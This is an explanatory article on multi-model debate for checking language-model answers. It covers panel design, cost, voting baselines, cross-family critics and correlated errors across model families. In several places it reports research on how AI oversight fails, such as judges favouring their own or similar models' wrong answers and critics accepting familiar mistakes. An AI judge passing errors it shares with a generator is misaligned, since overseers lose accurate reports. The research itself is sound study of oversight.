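# Multi-model debate for checking AI answers: how many generators and critics, from which model families, for how many rounds

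## What is a multi-model debate, and what has to be chosen to run one?

A multi-model debate checks the answers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, by giving several of them the same question. Each model first answers alone. It is then shown the others' responses and either revises its answer or raises objections. A fixed rule, such as a majority vote, turns the results into a single verdict. The procedure requires no retraining or access to a model's internals, so anyone who can send text to a few models can run it.

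People turn to multi-model debate when they suspect a model's answer may be wrong and have nobody who can check it. Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, reported a survey by the research company GWI in which 56% of UK business leaders had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. Some leaders now ask one AI to check another, which helps only if the second model does not make the same mistake. A debate organises this checking among several models, so that they can catch mistakes one would miss.

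### One question, three agents

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example that contains every step. Three copies of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2023, debate the value of 3 + 7 × 9 + 19 − 21 × 18, which is −293. Each copy is an agent, meaning one running instance of a model with its own place in the debate.

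1. **Independent answers.** Each agent receives the question and nothing else. The three answers are 378, −351 and −357. All are wrong and no two agree. (378 is the product 21 × 18 on its own.)
2. **Exchange.** The program that runs the debate copies the other two agents' answers, with their reasoning, into each agent's next prompt, and asks for an updated answer that treats them as advice.
3. **Revision.** The agents now answer −293, −293 and 19.
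4. **Readout.** A majority vote over the revised answers returns −293.

The readout is the rule that produces the verdict. It is usually a vote, though a separate model could also act as judge. In this case, a vote straight after step 1 could not have returned −293, because no agent had yet produced it. Du and colleagues chose the example to show that a debate can reach an answer no agent gave at first, but they also print debates in which the agents settle on a wrong answer.

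A second exchange would repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new answers, so the third agent would see two answers of −293 alongside its own 19. Another of their examples includes a second exchange, between two agents solving a word problem about gems in a treasure chest. One agent has the right total, 595, from the start. The other moves from 225 to 560 after the first exchange and reaches 595 only after the second. Its last message mostly restates the first agent's figures and agrees with them, so it is hard to tell whether it found its own error or just accepted the other agent's answer.

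Papers count these steps differently. Du and colleagues count the independent answers as the first round, so they would call the arithmetic case a debate of three agents and two rounds, although the agents read one another's answers only once. It is clearer to call the independent answers round 0 and count only exchanges as rounds. By that count, the arithmetic case has one round and the treasure chest case has two.

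### Generators and two kinds of critic

In the arithmetic case, every agent first proposes an answer and then responds to the other agents' answers. *Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) splits these two jobs between different agents. Generators answer in round 0, before seeing any other agent's response. In later rounds, each critic reads a summary of the other agents' responses and writes the best answer it can select or combine from them. A majority vote over the critics' last answers gives the verdict. Generators and critics together make up the panel.

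In *MADA-RL*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) run a plainer version of the same protocol with three generators and three critics, all adapted from one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The generators answer a mathematics problem in parallel. Each critic receives the problem and all three answers, unsummarised, in one prompt and writes its own solution. In any further rounds, the critics read the solutions that critics wrote in the previous round. Pulici and colleagues score the debate by the average accuracy of the critics' final answers, without taking a vote.

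Their training method shows what they want a critic for. A critic's training signal is its reward minus a baseline that depends on how well the generators did on the same problem:

A = 2 (R − G) + L

Here R is 1 if the critic is right and 0 if it is wrong, G is the share of generators that were right, and L is a smaller term that favours short answers. Leaving L aside, the critic gets the largest reward, 2, when it is right and every generator was wrong. If all three generators were right, it gets 0 for agreeing with them and −2 for giving a different answer. Critics trained without the baseline scored 0.8 percentage points lower, but chance could explain that gap, so it is uncertain how much the baseline adds.

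The word "critic" covers two different jobs in this literature. The critics in Subramaniam and in Pulici are *revising* critics, which read other agents' answers and return their own. A *reviewing* critic reads an answer and reports whether it is wrong, and perhaps where, without replacing it. In the arithmetic case, a reviewing critic would only have to reject −351, without finding −293.

The two kinds of critic can also fail in different ways. A revising critic may replace a correct answer with a wrong one, while a reviewing critic may accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one. After a rejection, somebody has to decide whether to request a new attempt, consult another critic, or give no answer. A high score for revising critics is therefore weak evidence of how well the same models would detect errors as reviewers, and pooling the two sets of results would be a mistake.

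### Where the idea came from

The older proposal comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and a human judge then picks the winner. The proposal rests on the claim that in this zero-sum game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". For example, asked where to go on holiday, one agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge has to follow only this line of argument, not compare every destination. In an idealised version with perfect debaters, a judge limited to fast computations could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in Go with a cap on the number of turns. The purpose was to train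 AI systems whose work people cannot check directly, and a trained agent would normally answer without a debate. The evidence at the time was slight. When two agents revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple classifier, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues later found, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), that human judges with limited access to a text could discern the truth about it from debates.

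In a paper first posted in 2023, Du and colleagues removed the judge and the opposing sides. Their agents all try to answer correctly and revise towards a common answer. With three copies of GPT-3.5 and one exchange, accuracy rose from 67.0% for a single agent to 81.8% on arithmetic, and from 77.0% to 85.0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A majority vote over six independent answers scored 75.0% and 81.0%. Each test had only 100 problems, so debate's four-point lead over the vote on GSM8K is about one standard error of either figure. The agents usually agreed by the end (89.3% consensus on arithmetic), and Du and colleagues describe them as relatively "agreeable", perhaps because of how developers train models to follow instructions.

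Most evidence about configuration concerns the second kind of debate. Pulici and colleagues say that they use the word "debate" in Du's sense and make no claim about persuasion. This focus on Du's procedure limits what the results can show about Irving's proposal. An agent loses a judged contest if it concedes, but it loses nothing in Du's procedure by agreeing with its peers, so agents that tend to give way in one may not do so in the other.

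### The four choices

Running such a debate requires choosing how many generators to use, how many critics, which model families they come from and how many rounds they debate. If every agent plays both roles, as in Du's version, the first two choices are replaced by one, the number of agents.

More generators produce more independent attempts, which makes it more likely that at least one is right. More critics provide more reviews of those attempts, and each extra round lets every critic respond to the latest revisions.

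A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a training lineage. A single-model panel uses copies of one model, while a mixed panel uses models from several families. Studies define families differently. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), for example, defines a lineage by vendor and generation, so two generations of one vendor's models count as separate lineages. Du and colleagues tried an early mixed panel of ChatGPT and Google's Bard on 20 GSM8K problems. ChatGPT alone solved 14, Bard alone solved 11, and the two in debate solved 17, which is encouraging, but the test was too small to be conclusive.

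The main smaller settings are the readout and how much of each answer the other models see. When Du's agents saw only their peers' final answers, without the reasoning, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 77.5% on arithmetic and from 71.1% to 63.0% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. But sharing the reasoning makes the debate expensive.

### What a debate costs

Suppose *n* agents each answer once, then answer again in each of *r* further rounds after reading every other agent's latest answer. That takes *n*(*r* + 1) model calls, and the agents read a total of *n*(*n* − 1)*r* answers. The amount of reading grows in proportion to the number of further rounds, but roughly with the square of the number of agents, because every agent reads every other agent's answer.

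The table below applies this to a small and a large debate under both ways of counting rounds. It assumes each answer is 300 tokens long. Tokens are the word fragments that models process and providers bill for.

| Debate | Model calls | Peer answers read | Peer text read (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, round 0 plus 2 exchanges | 9 | 12 | 3,600 |
| 5 agents, round 0 plus 4 exchanges | 25 | 80 | 24,000 |
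| 3 agents, "2 rounds" as Du and colleagues count | 6 | 6 | 1,800 |
| 5 agents, "4 rounds" as Du and colleagues count | 20 | 60 | 18,000 |

The second row takes 2.8 times as many calls as the first and 6.7 times as much reading. These counts change slightly when generators and critics are separate models. In Pulici and colleagues' setup, three generators and three critics make six calls, but the critics read nine answers in total, because each critic wrote none of the three originals and so reads them all. Reasoning models also write far more than 300 tokens, and this panel generated about 33,800 per question.

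Measured token counts show the same imbalance. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran panels of ten agents through round 0 and two exchanges, cutting each peer's reasoning to at most 140 tokens. On GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and more unusual numbers, ten copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B used 15,812 input tokens and 2,428 output tokens per problem. When the same agents revised their own answers without seeing anyone else's, they used 3,060 input tokens and 2,336 output tokens, so nearly all the tokens added by debate were input.

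Reading can also crowd out thinking. A model works within a context window, a limit on the text it can handle at once, and Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, express the trade-off as

*g* = *W* − *q* − (*n* − 1)*m* − *c*

where *W* is the window, *q* the length of the question, *m* the length of one peer's message, *c* a small fixed overhead and *g* the room left for the agent's own reasoning. Take a window of 4,096 tokens, a question of 100 and messages of 300, and ignore the overhead. An agent in a panel of three has 3,396 tokens left to reason in, an agent in a panel of five has 2,796, and in a panel of ten only 1,296. With a much larger window the squeeze all but disappears, though the user still pays for the reading.

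### The vote a debate has to beat

A debate among several agents often does better than a single answer from one of them, but it also uses many more model calls, so this comparison is a weak test of debate. A stronger test compares debate with a majority vote over independent answers, using the same number of calls for each.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the standard form of this baseline in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They put the same question to one model many times, with some randomness so that the reasoning varies, then discard the reasoning and keep the most frequent final answer. They expected correct reasoning to lead to the same answer more often than mistaken reasoning. With 40 samples, the method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. It needs answers that a program can match, such as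 a number or a multiple-choice letter, so Du and colleagues had no vote to compare with debate on their biography-writing task.

Self-consistency is the case *r* = 0 in the formula for calls. The agents never read one another's answers, and they use the whole call budget in round 0. Comparing self-consistency with debate therefore tests whether the next call helps more as a new answer or as a response to existing ones.

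It is less obvious whether to match a debate and a vote on calls, tokens or money. Du and colleagues matched the number of calls, comparing six independent answers with three agents that each answered twice. Ferreira and colleagues did the same on a larger scale, with 23 open-weight models (models anyone can download). They ran three, five or seven agents through round 0 and two exchanges, and compared them with votes over 9, 15 or 21 independent samples. The debates and votes generated almost the same amount of text, but the debates used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the agents kept re-reading one another's answers. A three-agent debate used as many total tokens as about 30 samples, not nine. Providers usually charge less for text a model reads than for text it writes, so a vote that cost the same money would probably have between nine and 30 samples. Even against the votes matched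 on calls, which used fewer tokens, debate only tied or lost in their experiments.

If a debate uses a mixed panel of models, the baseline vote should use the same models in the same proportions, as Ferreira and colleagues arranged. Otherwise the debate may look good only because one of its models is stronger than the one in the baseline.

In experiments by Pulici and colleagues, generators averaged 36.7% across five mathematics benchmarks, and critics that each read three answers averaged 41.9%. A critic could get part of that gain by copying the most common answer. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test a vote at the same inference budget, so the five-point gain may come more from having three answers to choose from than from criticism.

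## Why would a critic from another model family catch more errors?

A critic from another model family is more likely to catch a model's errors because models tend to accept reasoning that resembles their own. Suppose a model misreads a word problem and answers 24 when the right answer is 36. A second copy of that model, acting as the critic, will probably work through the problem again. If it misreads the question the same way, it will also get 24 and accept the answer. A critic from another developer, trained on different data, has a better chance of reading the question correctly and rejecting the 24.

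The critic could show that tendency because it repeats the generator's error when it solves the problem, or because it favours text that looks familiar. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found signs of repeated error in six small open-weight models that answer questions about medical images. When a model solved a question it had got wrong again, without seeing its earlier attempt, the new answer matched the old error or was compatible with it in 79.0% of cases. Hiding the first answer from a critic therefore does little to make its check independent.

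### Self-preference

Research on whether models favour familiar text began with models that judge writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare news summaries, and the models tended to prefer their own. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. As the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own text better, the models' preference for it grew.

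A model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, found that much self-preference is justified in this way, and that harmful self-preference persists mainly on questions the judge gets wrong. But a judge that cannot answer a question may also be guessing which answer is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. Only 10.4% of the self-preference they measured exceeded this control, and none did in their rerun of the news-summary experiment. Even with this control, some larger models showed a clear bias. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers by 19.3 percentage points.

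So pure favouritism towards one's own text looks like a small effect in most models, but resemblance may matter more than authorship. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Awuni, Achenie and colleagues had judges from four open-weight families compare pairs of answers, and no judge saw its own text. Answers still got 6.7 points more support from a judge of the same family than from the other judges. Same-family text was also about twice as predictable to the judge, word fragment by word fragment. Controlling for this predictability shrank the family effect in the researchers' regression by 61%, which they treat as a correlation and not as proof of the cause.

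Judges in these experiments mostly choose the better of two texts. A critic in a debate has to decide whether one answer is right.

### Checking within and across families

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test of that task, using 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model could act as a solver (generator) or a verifier (critic). The verifier read the problem and the answer, reasoned step by step and judged the answer correct or incorrect, without access to the true solution. The nine benchmarks covered school and competition mathematics (GSM8K and AIME), Sudoku, logical satisfiability puzzles, matrix multiplication, common sense, graduate-level science and two parts of MMLU.

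Lu and colleagues compared how models check their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. Their main comparisons use the 21 models that had gone through post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant or reasoner. The other 16 are base models, which have not gone through this stage.

Their definition of a family is unusual in two ways. They count the base and post-trained versions of a model as separate families, so a post-trained Qwen3 model checking a Qwen3 base model counts as cross-family. Their "DeepSeek" family consists of four Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its own R1 model, so a DeepSeek–Qwen pair counts as cross-family despite the shared ancestry. If lineage is what matters, both choices should make the gap between same-family and cross-family checking look smaller than it is.

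**Verifier gain.** A critic's true positive rate, *t*, is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its false positive rate, *f*, is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Other studies instead report recall, the share of wrong answers the critic rejects (1 − *f*), and the false-rejection rate, the share of correct answers it rejects (1 − *t*).

To combine the two rates into one measure of usefulness, Lu and colleagues imagine a solver that keeps producing answers until the verifier accepts one. If the solver is right with probability *a*, then on each attempt the verifier accepts a correct answer with probability *at* and a wrong one with probability (1 − *a*)*f*. Call the sum of these *s*. The chance that the first acceptance comes on attempt *k* and is correct is (1 − *s*)^(*k*−1) × *at*. Adding this up over every possible *k* gives *at*/*s*, which is the verifier's precision, the share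 of accepted answers that are correct. Verifier gain is precision minus the solver's own accuracy:

Gain = *at* / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*) − *a* = *a*(1 − *a*)(*t* − *f*) / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

If a solver gets 60 of 100 answers right, a critic that accepts 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones will accept 54 correct answers and 24 wrong ones. Its precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, is 54/78, or 69.2%, a gain of 9.2 points over the solver's accuracy. A second critic that accepts just as many correct answers but only 30% of the wrong ones will accept 12 wrong answers. Its precision is 54/66, or 81.8%, a gain of 21.8 points.

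The second form of the equation shows that a critic adds nothing when *t* = *f*, for example when it accepts every answer. Such a critic can still have high accuracy. If a solver is right 90% of the time, a critic that accepts all its answers is also right 90% of the time.

Lu and colleagues tested the formula on 144 solver–verifier pairs, with up to ten attempts per question. Predicted gains matched actual gains more closely as the number of attempts rose from three to ten. The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but solvers fail some questions nearly every time. Resampling doesn't help with those, so the predicted gain is roughly an upper limit.

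Gains from checking were smallest when models checked their own answers, somewhat larger within a family, and largest across families. Models that solved problems better were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

Part of this pattern may come from differences in the answers being checked. A strong model checking itself reads a strong solver's answers, but many of the answers it checks from other families come from weaker models. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 models and found that weak generators' errors are easier to detect. An accurate solver also has less room to improve. Strong models would therefore show small gains from self-checking even if they had no bias towards their own reasoning.

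The findings on similarity are harder to explain this way. For 12 of the models, Lu and colleagues converted each solution into a vector that represents its meaning and measured how close the solver's vectors were to the verifier's. The verifier accepted more wrong answers when its solutions were more like the solver's, both within families and across them. Across families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose. This suggests that having different developers is only a rough guide to how different two models are, and that they can still be too alike for one to check the other well.

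**Reasoning training.** Post-training made the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models better solvers but worse critics of their own answers. They accepted more of their own errors and their verifier gain fell, while their gain on other families' answers rose, especially for Qwen3. (Here "other families" includes the base models, whose errors may be easy to spot.)

One likely reason is that reasoning models already check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If an answer is still wrong after this check, the model has already missed the error once, so asking it to check again adds little. An outside critic would therefore have an advantage even if models had no bias towards familiar text.

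Verification helped most on mathematics, Sudoku and the logic puzzles. A filled-in Sudoku grid takes far less work to check than to produce. Checking a claim about biology takes much the same knowledge as making it, and gains on the factual benchmarks were lower. Matrix multiplication is mathematical, but it also isn't much easier to check than to do.

### One generator and three reviewers

Rejecting a wrong answer is only useful if a better one replaces it. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) tracked what happened after each rejection. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 olympiad problems once each, and three reviewers read the same answers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite itself, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, and Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. When a reviewer rejected an answer, Gemini saw the critique and revised the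 answer once.

| Reviewer | Recall | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52% |
| Same model | 0.85 | 35% | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.56 | 2% | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 52% |

The 12-point improvement with gpt-oss-20b was statistically significant (p = 0.0005), but the 6-point improvement from self-review was not (p = 0.146). The difference in final accuracy between the two reviewers was also not significant (p = 0.238), so this experiment doesn't prove that cross-family review gives more accurate answers than self-review. There is much stronger evidence that cross-family review rejects fewer correct answers, since gpt-oss-20b rejected one of the 52 correct answers and the same-model reviewer rejected 18.

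Self-review had the highest recall partly because it rejected 59 answers, while gpt-oss-20b rejected 28. Self-review caught 41 of the 48 wrong answers, but Gemini repaired only nine of them and replaced most of the others with different wrong answers. gpt-oss-20b caught only 27 wrong answers, but its critiques led to 12 repairs. Self-review also rejected 18 correct answers. Gemini kept 15 of these and changed the other three to wrong answers. Self-review's final accuracy was therefore six points lower, with three points due to fewer repairs and three due to correct answers that Gemini changed.

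A critic with many false alarms is a poor guide for revision but can still be a good filter, so a different rule for handling rejections could reverse the ranking. Self-review accepted 41 answers, of which 34 were correct, a precision of 83%. The critic gpt-oss-20b accepted 72, of which 51 were correct, or 71%. If the system discarded rejected answers and sampled new ones until the reviewer accepted one, self-review would score higher on the verifier-gain formula, but it would need about 2.4 attempts per accepted answer instead of 1.4. Self-review would also be the better choice for a user who would rather have no answer than a wrong one.

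Two problems with the set-up make the comparison less certain. A rate limit cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, and Tanveer counted these as acceptances, so its true recall is probably higher. The reviewers also received only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, with a note that earlier steps were missing, which may have made some of them more likely to reject a solution than if they had received all of it.

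Self-review also rejected 85% of the model's own mistakes, which is hard to reconcile with this section's opening explanation that models tend to pass their own mistakes. Gemini seems to have been a harsh reviewer in general, which raises the question of how much a critic's strictness and skill matter compared with its family.

### A different family, or just a better critic?

Tanveer's reviewers differ in skill as well as in family. Llama-3.1-8B also comes from another family, and it changed no answers. gpt-oss-20b is a very good checker for its size. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested this on 200 olympiad-style solutions that mathematicians had marked step by step. At judging whether a whole solution was correct, gpt-oss-20b reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones) of 83.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.7% and GPT-5 89.7%, while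 the much larger Llama-3.3-70B scored 57.0%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The weakest verifiers failed by marking nearly every step correct.

A critic's strictness also depends on its instructions. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared several prompts and found that one made models more likely to reject correct proofs, lowering GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%. Rewording the prompt may therefore remove some of the difference between two critics.

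A fairer test would give every critic the same wrong answers and allow for how lenient each critic is. Jin and colleagues came closest. Each of their six models judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh session and without knowing who had written them. They then used a statistical model to separate three effects: some critics accept more answers in general, some generators make more convincing errors, and a critic may be especially lenient towards its own errors. For all six models, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher when the critic had produced it. At those odds, a critic that accepts half of other models' errors would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

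This is good evidence that the mechanism exists apart from general leniency, at least in small models reading medical images. It is weaker evidence about families, because the comparison groups all the other models together and so does not show whether another model from the same family would be nearly as lenient.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes overlapped more with its own, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being marked (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version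 of the questions (51%, compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B).

Results from stronger models are less consistent. In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked their own and one another's proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the largest share of errors in its own work, as the mechanism predicts. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's errors rather than its own, and Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest for all three models to catch. The subtlety of the errors seems to have mattered at least as much as which model made them.

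Some of the benefit of a second critic may also come from starting a new conversation. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models handle the same error in their own output and in text from outside. On average, they failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct in outside text. A fresh copy of the same model, shown the answer as somebody else's, should avoid part of this problem without requiring a second provider. Starting fresh does not remove the whole effect, since Jin and colleagues used fresh sessions throughout and still found it.

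The newest comparison, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), uses a fresh session as its baseline. It tested reviewers on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. The table shows how four reviewers did when they saw only the finished text. F1 combines precision and recall into a single score.

| Reviewer | Planted errors found | F1 |
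|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, new session | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 27.0% |

No outside reviewer's F1 score differed significantly from that of Claude in a new session. GPT-5.4 found more of the errors, but it may be a better reviewer than the two Gemini models. One Claude review plus one GPT-5.4 review found significantly more errors than two Claude reviews, but not significantly more than two GPT-5.4 reviews. Song acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a more capable one.

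The experiment is also a weak test of shared mistakes because Claude planted the errors on purpose. They may not be the kind of errors it would make by accident and then overlook.

An outside critic with older or different training data can mistake a correct answer for an error. In Song's data, about 9% of the outside reviewers' false alarms seemed to come from gaps in their knowledge, and most of these were complaints that a real feature or tool did not exist.

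No experiment here compares same-family and different-family critics of equal skill and strictness on the same naturally occurring errors, so we can only guess how much family matters by itself. I would not swap a strong critic for a weak one just to get a different family, but between two critics that do equally well on questions with known answers, I would choose the one less similar to the generator.

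## How often do models from different families make the same mistake?

Models from different families make the same mistake much more often than they would if their errors were independent. This limits every panel, because a second model can correct the first only on questions they don't both get wrong. Researchers measure shared error in several ways, and a panel that looks diverse on one measure can look redundant on another.

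### Condorcet's jury theorem

The standard picture of unrelated errors comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In the theorem, a group votes on a question with two possible answers. Each voter is right with the same probability *p*, and the votes are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake makes another's no more or less likely. If *p* is above one half, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, with its accuracy approaching 100%. If *p* is below one half, its accuracy approaches zero.

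To see why, suppose two voters join a group with an odd number of members. They can change the verdict only if a single vote decided it, and in that case the existing majority is right with probability *p*. The new voters correct a wrong verdict if both are right, which has probability (1 − *p*)*p*², and overturn a right verdict if both are wrong, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*)². The correction is more likely whenever *p* exceeds one half.

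If voters make errors independently and each is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 78.4% of the time, a vote of five 83.7%, and a vote of nine 90.1%.

Real juries rarely meet the independence condition. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that jurors in a courtroom all rely on the same evidence. If it is misleading, a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the jury theorem's two premises, independence and competence, are in tension. Language models show the same tension. Their errors look more independent within a single type of question, where difficulty is roughly constant, but on some types most models are wrong more often than right, so a bigger panel does worse.

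For language models, the shared evidence is largely their training data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) lists overlapping data, similar training on human feedback and the common transformer architecture as possible reasons why GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made such similar forecasts. Their errors on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. These correlations overstate how often the models made the same mistake, because error here is the forecast probability minus the outcome. Two forecasters who correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will always have the same error, though neither has made a mistake. Questions with a known answer are a better test of shared mistakes.

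### Agreement on wrong answers

Imagine models A and B, from different families, answer 100 questions with four options each, and each gets 30 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about nine questions. Suppose instead that both are wrong on 17 and choose the same wrong option on 12 of those. Their agreement rate when both are wrong is 12/17, or 71%. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

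In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) calculated this rate for every pair of models on two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm and one run by the company Hugging Face. They then used regression to estimate what made a pair agree more.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 12.7% | 33.3% |
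| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Effect of sharing a company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of sharing a base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

(The last row adds three of their coefficients, one for each model's accuracy and one for the combination.) On Hugging Face's leaderboard, lineage matters more than accuracy. On Helm, which includes many commercial models, two accurate models from different companies are likely to share more wrong answers than two average models from the same company.

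Models from different companies can also be closely related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

A similar pattern appeared outside multiple choice, when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the gaps between their ratings and a human's had a correlation of about 0.65. Coming from the same company raised the correlation by only 0.02, which was not statistically significant. But rating a résumé is a matter of judgement, so some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with one person.

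Random guessing is a weak baseline because people who write exam questions try to make the wrong options tempting, so even unrelated test-takers will often choose the same one. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used a stricter baseline that accounts for each model's tendency to favour certain option positions. It compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. The models chose the same wrong option more often than the baseline predicted, but the excess was not significant, with only 12 questions that both got wrong. The models tended to give these shared wrong answers with high confidence.

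The reason models agree on a wrong answer makes little immediate difference to a panel. If the generator and the critic both choose the same tempting wrong option, the critic will not object to it.

### Similarity after allowing for accuracy

The agreement rate on wrong answers leaves out how often both models are wrong. Overall agreement has the opposite problem, since two accurate models will agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel and colleagues correct for this with a measure they call CAPA:

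similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, A and B are both right on 57 questions and choose the same wrong option on 12, so they agree on 69%. Two independent models with 70% accuracy would both be right on 49% of questions and would choose the same wrong option on 3%, which is a third of the 9% they would both get wrong. Chance agreement is therefore 52%, and similarity is (0.69 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.35. The score is 0 for independent models and 1 for identical ones. The full version uses the probability a model gives to each option, so it does not treat a 51–49 split and a 49–51 split as a complete disagreement.

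Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. More accurate models were more similar to each other. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Kim and colleagues found the same trend with a different measure, so it is unlikely to result from how similarity was calculated. However, both studies used models from early 2025 or before.

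In Goel and colleagues' study, nine judge models gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. The correlation between a judge's marks and its similarity to the model it was marking averaged 0.84, before controlling for accuracy. Kim and colleagues demonstrate a simple way this can happen by having judges mark other models against the judges' own answers. Such a judge passes a wrong answer whenever it has made the same mistake, and fails a right answer whenever its own is wrong. As a result, judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

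### Nine judges, two effective votes

To measure error correlation, researchers record a 1 for each wrong answer and a 0 for each right one, then correlate the two models' records. If the models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the correlation is

*r* = (share of questions both get wrong − *p*₁*p*₂) / √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

For A and B this gives (0.17 − 0.09)/0.21 = 0.38. Unlike the agreement rate, this measure counts every question that both models get wrong, even if their answers differ.

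Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often nine judges from seven model families made the same mistakes. The judges were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had already answered the same question, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct. The judges' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%.

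The correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.391 and ranged from 0.161 to 0.603. The highest was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the three most correlated pairs all combined models from different families. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) did find lower error correlation across families (0.26) than within them (0.36), but using different families hardly changed how often two models accepted the same false claim.

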